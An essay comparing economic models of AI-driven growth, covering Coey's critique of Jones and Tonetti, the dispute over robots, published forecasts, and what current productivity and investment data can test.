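In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI workers are part of the capital stock, along with lorries and office buildings. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, proposes adding digital workers, with their own investment and growth rate. He thinks they could relieve the model's main constraint, the slow growth of human labour.

Digital workers would matter because AI gets cheaper much faster than ordinary machines do. Suppose AI can do a task today at 100 times the cost of a worker. If its cost falls 40% a year and wages don't change, it will match the worker's cost in about nine years. If machines instead become 9.5% more cost-effective relative to workers each year, as in the computer industry, reaching that point would take 48 years. At 3.6% a year, it would take 128.

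This applies only to tasks that AI can already do at some price. A million more digital workers don't help rewire a house until a robot can do the wiring. A separate stock of AI workers therefore speeds up the automation of cognitive tasks, but physical tasks may still limit output.

### Where invention is directed

Coey also criticises the assumption of a single stock of ideas, because companies would aim their research at the tasks that limit output. Suppose these tasks make up a tenth of all tasks and 60% of costs. Research that improves every task by 1% raises output by 1%. If the same effort could improve only the limiting tasks by 10%, output would rise by about 6%.

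But companies have always had this incentive. Jones and Tonetti's accounting suggests that people have still barely got better at the tasks that weren't automated, so the most valuable tasks to improve may also be the hardest to improve. AI could change that, but the incentive alone is weak evidence that it will.

In GATE, by contrast, investors fund better chips and algorithms, while productivity in the rest of the economy doesn't grow. The model can therefore overstate progress in AI and leave out improvements elsewhere.

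A related criticism is that Jones and Tonetti don't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. If AI research has higher returns than research in general, as some estimates suggest, growth could accelerate sooner in a model with several stocks of ideas.

Coey also doubts that the rules for producing ideas will stay the same once AI does research. If keeping up the pace of ideas required research spending to rise 2.8% a year instead of 3%, Φ in the cautious simulation would go from 0.95 to 1.02, and growth would eventually explode. But the effect would be tiny in the first decades and small within the lifetime of anyone reading the forecast. With output growing 3%, the spare 0.2 points would raise the growth rate of ideas from 1% to 1.002% in the first year.

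Finally, Coey suggests that people and machines might do the hard tasks together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine either replaces a worker at a task or leaves the worker's productivity at that task unchanged. If some tasks always needed people, but AI tools made people 3% better at them each year, growth would settle at 3% instead of 0.5%.

Coey was responding to the January draft. The next version, released less than three weeks after his post, kept the single stock of ideas but gave the computer case as much prominence as the case in which past trends continue. This change partly addresses his complaint that the model relies too much on history, although Jones and Tonetti don't present it as a reply.

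### The number of consumption goods

Both models assume a single final good, so this assumption can't explain why their forecasts differ. It may make both forecasts too high, because it rules out the Baumol effect.

Suppose GATE's 23% growth in 2027 applied to half of what people buy, while productivity in the other half grew 2%. Total growth would start at 12.5%. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two halves were 0.5, total growth would fall to about 8% after ten years.

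Potlogea and Ho say that "Baumol effects" turned out weaker than they expected, but they use the term for bottlenecks between tasks in production, not the shift in consumers' spending. Jones and Tonetti tried a version of their model in which inventors create new goods. They report that it gave many of the same predictions but was much more complicated, so they left it for future work.

### The dispute over robots

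Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. He attributes nearly all of the difference to robots that can do general work, which he expects around 2030. After that, human labour would no longer limit growth, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks would stop mattering.

He says the model should produce his forecast if given his assumptions. A rough check supports him. Suppose machines do all the work from 2030, and each dollar of capital still produces $0.40 a year at first, with this figure then rising 10% a year to reach $1.04 by 2040. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital is by then growing about 16% a year. Since each unit of capital also produces 10% more than the year before, output grows about 27%.

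His forecast therefore depends mostly on the date of full automation. His claim that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from σ is less convincing, because the speed of automation matters much more than σ in the table above.

Jones doesn't mention the blog in his slides, but one of his examples works as an answer to it. Driverless cars finished a US government race in 2005, and more than 20 years later most driving still needs a person. This is a good reason to doubt that nearly all physical tasks will be automated by 2030, though one slow case doesn't show that every task will take as long.

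### What forecasters expect

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a wide gap in his chart between the forecasts of AI insiders and those of economists and institutions. The article adds that the two camps still disagreed widely when they had an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because of what they believed before they considered AI. People with striking views are probably more likely to publish a forecast, so the collection may not represent either group as well as a survey would.

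Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Amodei's figure of 10% to 15% growth a year and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of 30% or more. They also cite an Anthropic researcher who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100% a year. This may be too literal, since an economy that doubled twice in the decade would grow only 15% a year.

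Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is growth of 4% to 5% a year. At 4.5% a year, output after 15 years would be 44% higher than at 2%. This 44% gain is far above Acemoglu's estimate and well above the 4% gain by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's January draft.

The camps are also less distinct than they appear in the chart. Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his journal article, Jones (2026) thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. According to the author note, he went on leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which had approached him after he finished the article.

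### What the data can test so far

US growth has so far fallen short of the fast simulations. By 2026, US income per person grows more than 5% a year in the computer case, and faster still in Moore's Law Everywhere. In July, the Stanford tracker showed growth in US output and productivity still within its past range. This shortfall is clearer evidence against the simulations' dates than against their mechanism. Supporters could reasonably choose a later start date, since machines outside the computer industry have not begun to improve at the pace the simulations assume.

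The slow simulation is almost impossible to test because a gain of 4% by 2040 is 0.2 percentage points a year, much less than the ordinary variation in growth from one year to the next.

Productivity figures by industry are more informative but also ambiguous. Bontadini and colleagues attribute about half of US labour productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017, to making and using software. Industries that produce software make up only about 6% of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity growth. The acceleration began years before chat assistants appeared, so modern AI can't explain all of it.

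Bottlenecks would produce this concentration in one small part of the economy, but so would the early stage of any new technology. Bontadini and colleagues expect a long delay in other industries because firms have to redesign their work before they can use AI well. Neither growth model includes investment in this redesign.

Spending on AI is easier to observe. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects AI to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028 and two thirds by 2030 (Kotlikoff 2026, *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*). Net investment excludes the replacement of worn-out equipment and is a small part of US output, so half of it would still be far below GATE's recommended 24% of world output. Building data centres also raises GDP during construction, whether or not the AI inside them later raises productivity. Faster growth during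 an investment boom is therefore poor evidence for either model.

A better test would be the rate at which machines take over work from people, because the models differ on that rate by a factor of about seven. At GATE's pace, machines would take over more than a fifth of today's human work in two years. Official statistics don't measure this rate, and the change might not show up in employment figures if workers moved quickly to other tasks. Capital's share of income isn't a reliable substitute either, because in Jones and Tonetti's main path it stays near 37% even while growth accelerates.

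EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, or a 20% chance. The article also reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. If the US economy grew as fast as GATE's default forecast for the world, output per person would easily rise by 15%. Even Moore's Law Everywhere would fall short, with growth of roughly 9% in 2033.
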